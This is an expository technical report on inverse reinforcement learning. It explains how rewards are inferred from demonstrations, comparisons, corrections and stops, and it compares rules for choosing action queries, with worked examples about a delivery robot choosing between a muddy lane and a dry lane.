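# Human Feedback in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Action Queries, Corrections, Trajectory Comparisons and Judgements of Hypothetical Behaviour

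## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where a human can be asked

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives each state or action a number that is higher the more the engineer wants it, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write that function well. Most adults can drive, for example, but hardly any could state how much harder they would brake to save a minute of travel. IRL tries to infer a reward function that includes such trade-offs from how people drive.

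Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998; Rudolf Kalman had formulated a close relative, inverse optimal control, in 1964. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour and derived three algorithms for it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people want the reward for different reasons. A biologist who studies what motivates mice in a maze wants to know the reward itself. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is only a means to building a machine that performs the task well by the human's standards.

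In the simplest version of the problem, the human demonstrates the task and gives no further input. Recorded demonstrations are usually consistent with many possible rewards. They also take up scarce human time, and Bajgar and colleagues add that the risky situations where reliable behaviour matters most may be rare in naturally occurring data. A learner can therefore ask the human what to do in a chosen state, accept corrections while it acts, ask the human to compare two pieces of behaviour, or ask for a judgement of hypothetical behaviour.

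### States, policies and values

A delivery robot stands at a fork where two lanes lead to the customer's door. Both lanes are too narrow to turn round in. The direct lane takes four steps, two of them through mud. The other lane avoids the mud and takes seven steps.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (here, the squares on which the robot can stand), actions (the moves), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. IRL methods often assume that the learner knows all of this and lacks only the reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

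G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The value V(s) is the expected return from following a policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from the start, and V and Q refer to the optimal policy unless stated otherwise.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, each muddy square adds a further −3, and there is no discounting. The return is then −7 for the dry lane and −10 for the muddy lane. So at the fork, Q is −7 for turning towards the dry lane and −10 for going straight on, and V is −7.

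These sums depend on two properties of a route, its number of steps and its number of muddy squares. IRL researchers call such properties features and usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so they only need to infer one weight per feature. If Φ(ξ) lists the discounted feature totals of a trajectory ξ and w lists the weights, the return is w·Φ(ξ). The dry lane has features (7, 0), the muddy lane has features (4, 2), and the weights are (−1, −3). Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also write V and Q as w multiplied by expected feature totals.

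### Why demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous

If the human steers the robot down the dry lane, the natural reading is that mud is bad, but many other rewards fit the choice equally well. One, which appears in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it always solves the problem. A constant reward does the same in a task that never ends, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a solver may return a degenerate reward of this sort depending on how it breaks ties. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another that is easy to construct. It gives 0 whenever the robot does what the expert did and −1 otherwise, which makes the expert optimal without using any information about mud.

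Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring, among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, one that maximises the difference in value between the expert's policy and the next-best policy. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but the preference is the analyst's and is not based on evidence about the human.

Some of the rival rewards look sensible, such as those produced by potential shaping. Potential shaping gives every square s an arbitrary number, its potential Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The robot gains a square's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so over a whole journey the additions cancel, except for the potential of the starting square, which no action can change. Every Q-value in state s therefore shifts by the same amount, the differences between actions do not change, and an expert behaves the same under both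 rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such transformations for several sorts of data, including trajectory comparisons, and shows that the reward stays only partly identifiable even with infinite data.

Recordings of an expert give no information about places the expert never goes. If the human always takes the dry lane, the recordings cannot show a pothole halfway along the muddy one. An older definition of compatible rewards required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the policy earn the highest expected return from the start, and they prove that the action a reward favours outside the visited states then does not affect whether it is compatible. This is harmless for a robot that always sets out from the same fork, because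 it will not reach those states either, but the robot may act badly if someone sets it down in the muddy lane.

They also prove a limit on what can be learned from a single deterministic expert. If the learner does not know where the untaken actions lead, then every reward that it can be sure is compatible gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. People often accept an unpleasant first step for the sake of what comes later, but this learner can never safely conclude that the expert did so. IRL then comes close to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without explaining them. Knowing where an untaken action leads lifts the restriction, provided that it leads somewhere different from the expert's action.

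Larian and colleagues show that some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited feedback in a single MDP, so more demonstrations in the same environment cannot remove all of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that for a class of noisy experts, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it observes behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

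How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. According to Skalse and colleagues, the data suffice for an application if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in that application as the true reward. For example, the owner of a delivery service does not need to know whether the penalty for a muddy square is 2 or 20 if the robot would take the dry lane under every reward that fits the data.

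### Ruling rewards out, or weighing them

A learner that intends to ask questions needs a running record of which rewards are still in play. It can keep a list of constraints. If the human prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to trajectory ξ⁻ and makes no mistakes, the true weights must satisfy

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

The inequality divides the space of weights in half and rules out one side. The weights that satisfy every such inequality form the feasible reward region. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of this region, counting only weight vectors of length 1 or less so that the volume is finite.

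At the fork, let c be the cost of a step and m the extra cost of a muddy square. If the human picks the dry lane, we infer that 7c ≤ 4c + 2m, or m ≥ 1.5c, so the mud on one square is at least as bad as one and a half steps. Suppose that at another fork the dry lane takes twelve steps, the muddy lane is the same as before, and the human goes through the mud. Then m ≤ 4c. Together, the two choices place m between 1.5c and 4c. Another fork could narrow this range, but no fork could fix the overall scale, because doubling both costs changes no choice. The zero reward, where c = m = 0, also satisfies every constraint.

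Constraints can allow for imperfect demonstrators. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator a declared bound ε on how far their return falls short of the best possible, and keep the rewards under which everyone stays within their bound. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) contains a similar definition for an expert whose shortfall lies in a known range. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges Kim and colleagues' set of rewards. They prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the discounted share of time they spend on state-action pairs that nobody had visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. Visiting new pairs therefore helps, while an unreliable demonstrator who only revisits old ones may add nothing. A declared bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

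The alternative is to keep a probability for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), showed how to combine prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions. By Bayes' rule the posterior over rewards, given data D, is

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

The term P(D | r) requires a model of how people act when r is what they want. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better options with exponentially higher probability but does not always pick the best:

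P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over all actions b]

Here Q is the optimal Q-function under r, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the human picks the better action. At the first fork, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 3 for mud, the dry lane is better by 3. A human with β = 0 chooses at random and takes the dry lane half the time. This rises to 57 per cent with β = 0.1 and 95 per cent with β = 1, and it approaches 100 per cent as β grows without limit.

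*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule by assuming that a person settles for choices that are good enough. It fixes how far the choices fall short of the best on average and assumes nothing else about them, which means taking the distribution with maximum entropy. That distribution is the Boltzmann rule, and a larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

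This model needs no special rule to reject the zero reward. If nothing mattered to the human, they would be equally likely to choose either lane, and ten dry-lane choices in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. With a mud penalty of 3 and β = 1, the probability is about 0.6. Occasional mistakes are also useful, because their frequency carries information about how much was at stake. Bajgar and colleagues remark that assuming a perfect expert makes the reward harder to identify. But β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so the scale of the reward has no meaning until β is fixed. Bajgar and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, treat β as known. The ambiguity from potential shaping also remains, since shaping doesn't change the differences between Q-values.

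Kim and colleagues object to the probabilistic approach because the reward that makes the data most probable tends to favour whatever demonstrators did often, whether or not it was good. They construct datasets on which their constraint set gets arbitrarily close to the right rewards, while a maximum-entropy estimator and a ranking-based one each keep a fixed error. The datasets were built to show this failure, and both estimators return a single reward, whereas a full posterior would keep many. Still, constraints require someone who can vouch for the demonstrators, while likelihoods require someone who can describe their mistakes. The exact posterior is also often infeasible to compute, and Jeon and colleagues note that practical work either approximates it or uses only the single most likely reward.

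### Every answer as a choice

So far the human has only acted. The same machinery takes in other kinds of feedback once each of them counts as a choice among options, and this is the idea of Jeon and colleagues, who call it reward-rational choice. It has two ingredients. One is the set of options from which the human picked. The other is a grounding, a map ψ from each option to the robot behaviour for which it stands, because a reward function can score a trajectory but cannot score a shove or the press of a button. The probability that the human picks option c is then

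P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / [sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′]

where r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for.

| Feedback | Options open to the human | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory that the human could have shown | That trajectory |
| Answer to an action query | The actions available in the chosen state | That action, scored by its Q-value |
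| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push that the human could have given at that moment | The robot's trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Stop | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Standing still from that moment on, or the planned trajectory run to its end |

As the row for stops shows, the framework lets the learner treat a command as a comparison. An owner who presses the off switch could have done nothing, so the press implies that they rate a robot standing still on that square above the rest of the planned run. The learner can apply this preference to the next delivery.

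The choice sets are partly a modelling decision. Larian and colleagues treat a correction as a choice between just two trajectories, the robot's own and the improved one. Jeon and colleagues call that variant an "improvement" and use the larger set only for physical pushes. For demonstrations, Larian and colleagues score each action by its Q-value and multiply the actions' probabilities, whereas the table lists a demonstration as a single choice among whole trajectories.

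What a human's answer reveals about the reward depends on how the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot may cross a rug on its way to a goal. A comparison of two paths that both reach the goal eliminates the rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about the value of the goal. A demonstration eliminates more rewards, because some of the trajectories the human passed over never reach the goal.

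In a comparison, the set of options is explicit because the human sees both, whereas in demonstrations, corrections and stops it is implicit. Implicit sets are powerful because the human can search through possibilities that nobody could list on a screen. But as Jeon and colleagues concede, they are also risky because the learner never observes the set and may assume the wrong one. For example, it may take a weak push on the robot's arm as a sign of a weak preference when the owner could reach the arm with only two fingers.

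Authors differ on whether to call all of this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Jeon and colleagues use the term for learning from demonstrations, and so do Skalse and colleagues, who treat comparisons as a separate source of data within the wider field of reward learning. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, put comparisons under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a term familiar from the training of language models. Larian and colleagues use IRL for inference from human feedback in general. This report follows the broad usage and includes learning from comparisons alone, because the unknown reward and the formula that connects an answer to it are the same.

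### One answer, worked by hand

In this version of the first fork, each step subtracts 1 from the return, and the learner considers only two possible rewards, A and B, giving each a probability of 0.5. Under A, each muddy square subtracts a further 2, so the muddy lane returns −8 and the dry lane −7. Under B, each muddy square subtracts a further 1, so the muddy lane returns −6 and the dry lane still returns −7. The learner shows the human both lanes, and the human prefers the dry one. The dry lane's return minus the muddy lane's is +1 under A and −1 under B.

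With β = 1, the probability of this answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 if A is true and 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.27 if B is true. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | answer) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

which leaves 0.27 for B. One answer from a rather unreliable person has moved the learner from an even bet to roughly three to one.

With β = 5, the same answer has probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993 under A and 0.007 under B, and the posterior is 0.993 for A and 0.007 for B. The posterior has changed only because the learner makes a different assumption about how reliably the human answers.

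In this example, each answer multiplies the odds by e^β, assuming the answers are independent given the reward. One answer at β = 5 therefore counts for as much as five agreeing answers at β = 1. An answer followed by a contrary one at the same β returns the odds to even. At β = 0 the factor is 1, so the learner learns nothing however many questions it asks. As β goes to infinity, a single answer eliminates reward B permanently, which is equivalent to imposing the constraint w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0. The constraint method is thus the Bayesian method with a human who never makes mistakes. If the human does make one, the true reward is eliminated and no later answer can restore it. Errors in the assumed β can also do harm in less extreme cases.

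### Choosing the next question

Some questions are not worth the human's time. Suppose the learner had shown the human two dry routes, one of four steps and one of seven. The shorter route is better by 3 under both reward A and reward B, so the human's answer could not have helped the learner distinguish between them. Before asking a question, a learner can rank the possible queries by a score called an acquisition function. A good acquisition function gives this query a score of zero.

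The most principled score in common use is expected information gain. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution; an even bet between two rewards has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Before it asks, the learner works out the posterior that would follow each possible answer, takes the entropy of each, averages them by how likely the answers are, and subtracts the average from the present entropy:

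gain = H(now) − average of H(after the answer)

For the query at the fork with β = 1, either answer leaves a 0.73 to 0.27 split, whose entropy is 0.84 bits, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. With β = 5, the expected gain is 0.94 bits. The learner cannot make the human more reliable, but it can choose a scene where the answer is more informative. If the muddy route has six muddy squares and the dry route is nine steps longer, the difference in reward is +3 under A and −3 under B. With β still at 1, the expected gain rises to 0.72 bits, more than four times as much for the same effort from the same person.

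Jeon and colleagues use the same score to choose between kinds of feedback, and point out that it can easily include the human time each kind takes. Their rule is greedy, meaning that it selects the best next question without planning a series.

Sometimes the learner should aim to reduce its regret rather than to learn the reward. Regret is the reward lost by following the learner's policy instead of the best one, or V(s) for the optimal policy minus V(s) for the learner's. If the robot takes the dry lane, its regret is 1 under reward B, since the muddy lane would have returned −6, and 0 under reward A. The expected regret of taking the dry lane is 0.5 before the human answers and 0.27 after one answer at β = 1. Bajgar and colleagues show that the two aims can call for different queries. An apprentice, which only needs to act well, has nothing more to gain in a state once it can tell which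 action is better there, but a learner meant to recover the reward still has reason to ask how much better. The paper offers an acquisition function for each aim: one measures expected information gain about the reward, and the other measures expected information gain about the regret of the learner's policy in each state.

The learner repeatedly estimates the posterior from the feedback so far, scores the available queries, and asks the human the best one. In the version that Bajgar and colleagues study, a query is a starting state, the answer is a full demonstration from there, and the loop ends when the budget of demonstrations runs out. Their example is a grid with mud, water and lava, whose rewards the learner does not know. At the stage they show, a demonstration from the bottom right corner is expected to give the most information. A user who needs a guarantee can also check whether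 the policy is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its expected return is within ε of the best possible. At the fork, with β = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, three agreeing answers are enough because they raise the probability of reward A to 0.953.

All this assumes a human who will answer about any state on request. Lazzati and colleagues consider this far from realistic, since most applications supply a fixed set of recordings and no further access to the expert. That is plainly true for archives of highway driving. The objection has less force where a person is already standing next to the robot, and that person may well intervene before the learner asks anything. The human decides when to make a correction or take over, so the learner has no query to score and only has to perform the estimate and the update.

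## Asking which action to take in a chosen state

In an action query, the learner presents one state and the human replies with the action they would take there. The delivery robot might show its owner a picture of a fork in the road on the far side of town and ask which way to turn. The state and the reply form one state-action pair, and the learner updates its posterior as it would for one step of a demonstration.

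A demonstration contains many such pairs, but the route determines which ones. Once the human has turned into the dry lane, which is too narrow to turn round in, the robot learns almost nothing from the remaining steps. With action queries, the learner can ask only about states where it is unsure. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, point out that it can even ask about states it may never encounter.

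The learner still has to choose which state to ask about. Two of the rules below choose states where the candidate rewards imply different best actions, and the other two are based on how much return depends on getting the action right.

### Asking where the policy is uncertain

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) was the first paper to apply active learning to IRL. Its goal was to estimate the reward, but its method scored states by uncertainty about the policy, because a learner can be very unsure of the reward and still know what to do. In a state with only one available action, for example, every reward leads to the same choice.

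Each candidate reward r implies a policy, and so a probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The posterior over rewards therefore gives a distribution over the possible values of π(s, a). The learner cuts the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and works out the posterior probability μ(k) that π(s, a) lies in bin k. The score of a state is the entropy of this distribution, averaged over the actions:

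H(s) = −(1/|A|) × [sum of μ(k) log μ(k) over all bins k and actions a]

where |A| is the number of actions. The learner queries the state with the highest score. At the first fork, with rewards A and B equally likely, the optimal policy takes the dry lane with probability 1 under A and 0 under B. Half of the posterior sits in the top bin and half in the bottom one, so the fork scores 1 bit.

The simplest experiment in the paper has 21 states in a line from −1 to 1, and a reward that peaks at 0.15. The learner begins with the correct moves for the three states at each end, so the peak could be anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8. In the run that Lopes and colleagues show, the rule selects 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is roughly a bisection search. After those four answers, no uncertainty remains about the best action in any state.

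Results on larger problems depended on what the learner already knew about the reward. In a 15 × 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the learner needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random states. In a 10 × 10 grid where each cell's reward could vary independently, choosing the states had no apparent advantage over asking at random. Such a reward can produce any policy, so the right action in one cell has no bearing on the right action in the next, and the learner has to ask about every cell. Active learning helps when states share features, as the muddy squares do.

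Estimating the posterior takes much more time than scoring the states. The learner has to solve the whole MDP for each reward the sampler tries, and in a grid with 100 states it needed around 12,000 samples. Lopes and colleagues reduced this to about 70 solved MDPs by first finding the most probable reward and then sampling only near it. This shortcut can miss equally plausible rewards elsewhere.

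Bajgar and colleagues object to the rule itself, because a learner can be uncertain about the expert's policy in a state where the learner has nothing left to decide. Their example has two states, each with two actions, and an expert with β = 2. In the first state, one action is worth 1 and the other is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability. The expert takes the second action, which is better in both cases, with probability 0.9997 if it is worth 5 and 0.99999 if it is worth 7. In the second state, each action is independently worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9. The two actions are equally good with probability 0.82, and each is the better one with probability 0.09. The expert takes the first action with probability 0.5 if the two are equally good, 0.88 if the first is better and 0.12 if the second is better.

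The entropy of these distributions is 1 bit for the first state and 0.86 bits for the second. Entropy depends on how evenly the posterior is spread over distinct values, not on how close those values are, so 0.9997 and 0.99999 count as two different policies. A learner that uses this score therefore asks about the first state, where it already knows what to do.

However, the rule that Lopes and colleagues published avoids this mistake because it sorts the probabilities into K bins. Both 0.9997 and 0.99999 fall in the top bin unless K is larger than 2,981. The first state therefore scores 0, while the second keeps its 0.86 bits for any K of 3 or more. Lopes and colleagues introduced the bins for a different reason, to avoid the awkward properties of entropy for continuous distributions.

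This protection is incomplete because it depends on whether π is the optimal policy for each reward or the Boltzmann policy of a fallible expert, which Lopes and colleagues do not specify. Cohn and colleagues read it as the optimal policy, with ties split evenly, in which case the first state scores 0 for any β. If π is the Boltzmann policy, the problem returns when the expert is noisier. With β = 0.25 and ten bins, the expert's two possible probabilities in the first state are 0.73 and 0.82, which fall in different bins. That state then scores 1 bit again, while the state where the learner needs help scores 0.44.

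### Halving the set of candidate rewards

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ask where the candidates disagree, but with a score simple enough that they can bound the number of questions. The learner starts from a finite list of candidate rewards and works out the best action in every state under each of them. It then treats the candidates as voters whose weights are their posterior probabilities. In state s, candidate r casts a vote h(s, a) of +1 for the action it makes optimal and −1 for every other action. The margin of the winning action is

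W(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of [sum of P(r) h(s, a) over all candidates r]

W is 1 where all the candidates agree and 0 at the first fork, where A and B are equally likely and favour different lanes. The learner queries the state with the smallest margin. When the candidates split into two equally weighted groups, either answer makes about half of them less likely, as in a binary search.

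The full algorithm also handles the case where two states have clear but different winners and only one candidate distinguishes between them. The learner then picks one of the two states at random, and the question effectively tests that candidate.

After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate that recommended the human's action by g, the assumed probability of a correct answer. It multiplies the others by b, the assumed probability of any particular wrong answer, and rescales. Unlike the Boltzmann update, this one does not depend on how much better the chosen action was. The learner multiplies a candidate's probability by b whether the human's action was slightly worse or far worse than the one that candidate recommended.

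In return there is a guarantee. With N candidates, the probability that the learner's favourite is the wrong one after t answers is at most N(1 − λ)^t, so the probability of error is below δ once

t ≥ (1/λ) ln(N/δ)

The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The rate is λ = κ × min{(1 − c\*)/2, 1/4}. The coherence parameter c\* is lower when the available states can split the candidates more evenly. κ is the smallest value of (g − b)(g\*/g − b\*/b) over all states, where g\* and b\* are the true probabilities of a right and a wrong answer.

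If there are two actions and the human answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes 80 per cent, then κ is 0.375 and λ is at most 0.094. With 500 candidates, 99 answers guarantee an error probability below 5 per cent, and 1,000 candidates require about seven more. The theorem gives a guarantee only if the learner overestimates how often the human errs, because κ is zero when the learner assumes the true error rate.

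The guarantee also requires that the list include the true reward, or one with the same optimal policy, and that each candidate have a single best action in every state. A chain must also connect every pair of states, with each link changing the recommended action under at most one candidate. This last condition fails if the list is rich enough to produce every possible policy, and Melo and Lopes then expect active learning to save very little, which agrees with the 2009 result on the 10 × 10 grid. If states have several optimal actions, c\* can reach 1, which again leaves no guarantee, although a modified algorithm can still find one good action in each state. Melo and Lopes also suggest asking the yes-or-no question "Is this action optimal here?", which restores the stronger result.

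In the experiments, the learner chose among 500 candidate rewards, always including the true one, and knew the human's error rate exactly. Many states had several optimal actions. The theorem does not cover this setup, yet the learner needed far fewer answers than in the calculation above. In a driving task with 16,875 states, it identified the true reward after about 10 answers. A 900-state maze with "trap" rooms took about 20. This may be because the maze's true reward was zero everywhere except at the goal and the other candidates were similarly sparse, so many of them recommended the same actions over large areas. The number of answers needed seems to depend more on how often the candidates recommend the same actions than on the number of states. These results are optimistic, because a real user's reward is unlikely to be among 500 listed candidates.

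### Asking where an answer would raise the return

A state can divide the candidates evenly and still be irrelevant to the robot's work. Suppose a street where the robot never delivers has a fork with one gravel lane, and the learner has no information about whether the owner minds gravel. The uncertainty is as great as at the first fork, but the owner's answer would not improve any delivery.

Cohn and colleagues score a query by how much they expect the answer to increase the return from the robot's current state. For each possible answer a to a query about state s, the learner updates the posterior, computes the best policy for that posterior, and compares it with the policy it would otherwise have followed:

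gain(s, a) = V(new policy) − V(old policy)

Both values are expected returns from the current state under the updated posterior. As with expected information gain, the learner then averages over the possible answers:

expected gain(s) = sum of P(a | s) × gain(s, a) over all actions a

At the first fork, with A and B equally likely, both lanes have an expected return of −7, and we suppose the robot takes the dry one. If the human (with β = 1) also chooses the dry lane, the robot keeps its choice and gains nothing. If the human chooses the muddy lane, the probability of B rises to 0.73, the muddy lane's expected return rises to −6.54, and the robot gains 0.46 by switching. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected gain from asking is 0.23. This is in the same units as the return, so the learner can compare it with the penalty for interrupting the human. If an interruption is as bad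 as a quarter of a step, the robot should not ask.

The best question may be about a state other than the robot's current one. At the longer fork with six muddy squares, the two choices differ in value by 3 instead of 1, so the human's answer is more reliable. Asking about that fork would give a robot at the first fork an expected gain of 0.45, even if it never goes near the longer one.

Computing the score is slow. A policy's expected return over many possible rewards equals its return under the average reward, so the learner needs to plan only once for each posterior. But each possible answer to each possible query gives its own posterior, so choosing one question in a grid with 441 states and four actions takes 1,764 plans. In the implementation by Cohn and colleagues, the uncertainty rule of Lopes and colleagues scored a query about 200 times faster.

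The rule is also greedy, so the series of questions it produces need not be the best series. Cohn and colleagues tested this in Puddle World, a grid of 21 × 21 cells in which two regions of unknown position give off reward or penalty, with 2,500 possible settings of the reward. The operator was a program that always answered optimally. For the first question, expected gain gave the lowest loss at every discount factor they tried. Over a sequence of five questions, the result depended on the discount:

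- At 0.2, where only the next few steps matter, expected gain was clearly ahead throughout, and the uncertainty rule did about as well as random questions.
- At 0.9, expected gain was ahead for the second to fourth questions.
- At 0.99, the uncertainty rule overtook it on the fourth and fifth.
- At 0.999, expected gain was ahead again. The agent would spend so long near the goal that brushing against the puddle on the way hardly mattered, so the learner asked mainly about the area around the goal.

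Choosing questions by expected gain takes advantage of an asymmetry in the task, such as a start state or a goal that dominates the return. When the task has no such asymmetry, spreading the questions more evenly across states can work better.

Their second task was simulated driving, with 1,000 possible rewards and infinitely many states. Neither rule could score every state, so each picked from a random sample, and the uncertainty rule, which was faster, could search a larger one. It did better when the rules had less than about three seconds to choose a question. With more time, it stopped improving and the expected gain rule overtook it.

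Cohn and colleagues therefore combined the two rules. Their hybrid uses the uncertainty rule to rank 16 random states, then calculates expected gain for each state, starting with the top-ranked, until time runs out. For a single question, it matched or beat both rules at every time limit. Over a series of questions, with about two seconds to choose each one, the uncertainty rule on 400 candidates beat expected gain on two. The hybrid beat both by ranking 16 states and calculating expected gain for the top two, and the ranking added about 4 per cent to the computing time. Calculating expected gain for four random candidates eventually did better than the hybrid, but took four seconds a question. The hybrid works because an answer that the learner can already predict rarely changes its policy, so the uncertainty rule can quickly discard most of the worthless queries.

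Melo and Lopes's results give weaker support for the extra computation. On random MDPs with 10 states, expected gain took many times as long as their binary search and was slightly less accurate. The policies from the two methods lost about the same return. Cohn and colleagues would expect the least benefit on MDPs like these, which had no particular structure.

### Asking where the policy could lose most

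Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also score the loss of return, but they concentrate on bad outcomes. Their rule, ActiveVaR, takes the policy that is optimal for the most probable reward and calculates its regret from a given state if some other reward were the true one. Value-at-risk, a measure borrowed from finance, is a quantile of this loss. The 0.95 value-at-risk is the loss that the policy stays within with 95 per cent posterior probability. The learner samples rewards from the posterior, calculates the loss from every state under each sample, sorts each state's losses to find its value-at-risk, and queries the state where this is highest. It doesn't have to plan for each possible answer, and it can reuse the Q-values computed while estimating the posterior. Brown and colleagues describe it as faster than the uncertainty rule as well.

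The scores differ when applied to the same three forks. The robot starts every delivery at the first fork, and A and B are equally likely. Preferences about gravel are as uncertain as those about mud, and independent of them.

| Fork | Policy uncertainty | Vote margin (lowest is best) | Expected gain | 0.95 value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fork, where the wrong lane costs 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.23 | 1 |
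| Longer fork, where the wrong lane costs 3 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.45 | 3 |
| Gravel fork, where the wrong lane costs 1 and the robot never goes | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The uncertainty rule and binary search cannot distinguish between the forks. Value-at-risk identifies the fork where a wrong action has serious consequences, but it scores the gravel fork as high as the first fork because it treats every state as a possible starting point.

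The learner can also use value-at-risk to decide when to stop, finishing once the highest score of any state falls below a threshold that the user considers safe. At the first fork, the 0.95 value-at-risk stays at 1 until a third answer in favour of the dry lane brings the probability of B below 0.05, and then it falls to 0. Since a raw loss is hard to interpret, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing it by the optimal return, so that a user can ask for a policy within, say, 5 per cent of the best. This works only if returns are positive. At the fork, where the best return is −7 or −6, the percentage would be negative.

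In one of their examples, a grid has cells of four colours with unknown rewards. After one demonstration, ActiveVaR and the uncertainty rule choose the same first query. For the second, the uncertainty rule selects another state next to a blue cell, whereas ActiveVaR selects one next to a yellow cell. Every route from the states on the right passes through blue, so no policy could avoid it, however bad it is, and there is no loss to prevent.

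In 8 × 8 grids with 48 randomly generated features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than the uncertainty rule or random queries. With 48 weights for 64 cells, an answer about one cell probably constrains the others weakly, much like the case where Lopes and colleagues found no benefit in choosing states. A rule that ignores inconsequential decisions can still reduce the number of questions needed in such a case.

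Brown and colleagues also tried the rule on a robot learning to set a table. The robot generates 50 random arrangements of the objects, selects the one where its placement of a vase or a spoon could be furthest from what the human wants, and asks where the object should go. Over 100 trials with simulated answers, this led to smaller placement errors than random questions. The calculated value-at-risk stayed above the actual worst error and moved closer to it as answers accumulated. In a driving simulator, where the researchers gave the initial demonstrations by keyboard, the queries moved towards rarer situations as the number of demonstrations increased. That test had no known true reward, so it could not show whether those queries improved the driving.

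The weakness that Bajgar and colleagues found comes from measuring the loss over everything that follows a state. In their example, two actions in a first state both lead to a second state, but one gives a reward of +2 and the other −2. In the second state, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and then the task ends. The learner does not know which action is which in either state. A policy that chooses wrongly in both states loses 4 + 20γ from the first state. This happens with probability 1/4, so it sets the 0.9 value-at-risk. From the second state, the value-at-risk is 20. (Bajgar and colleagues give half of each figure, which leaves the comparison unchanged.) If γ is above 0.8, the learner asks about the first state, although most of the loss there comes from the choice in the second.

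If the robot is equally likely to start in either state and γ is 0.9, the expected regret is 10.5 before any question. A correct answer about the first state reduces it to 9.5, and one about the second reduces it to 1. The expected-gain rule would ask about the second state. So would PAC-EIG, the information-gain rule that Bajgar and colleagues propose, unless its error tolerance is too small. They suggest repairing ActiveVaR by using immediate regret, which is the loss from one wrong action followed by optimal behaviour. This loss is 4 in the first state and 20 in the second.

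The mistake does little harm in this example, because once the human has answered about the first state, its value-at-risk falls to 18 and the learner asks about the second state next. With a longer chain of decisions, the learner could waste more questions. But Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR a strong option, and it roughly matched their own rules in one of their two random gridworlds.

### Whether people can answer

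These rules all assume that a person can look at an isolated state and name the best action. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum argue that people are not used to working out the optimal action in a single state without context, and that some users do not understand the robot's actions. They use this to motivate a query in which the robot shows a whole trajectory and the human marks the good and bad parts. Cohn and colleagues, by contrast, call action queries "arguably quite natural" to answer. Their experiments cannot settle the question, because a program played the operator. Programs also gave nearly all the answers in the other experiments on action queries described here.

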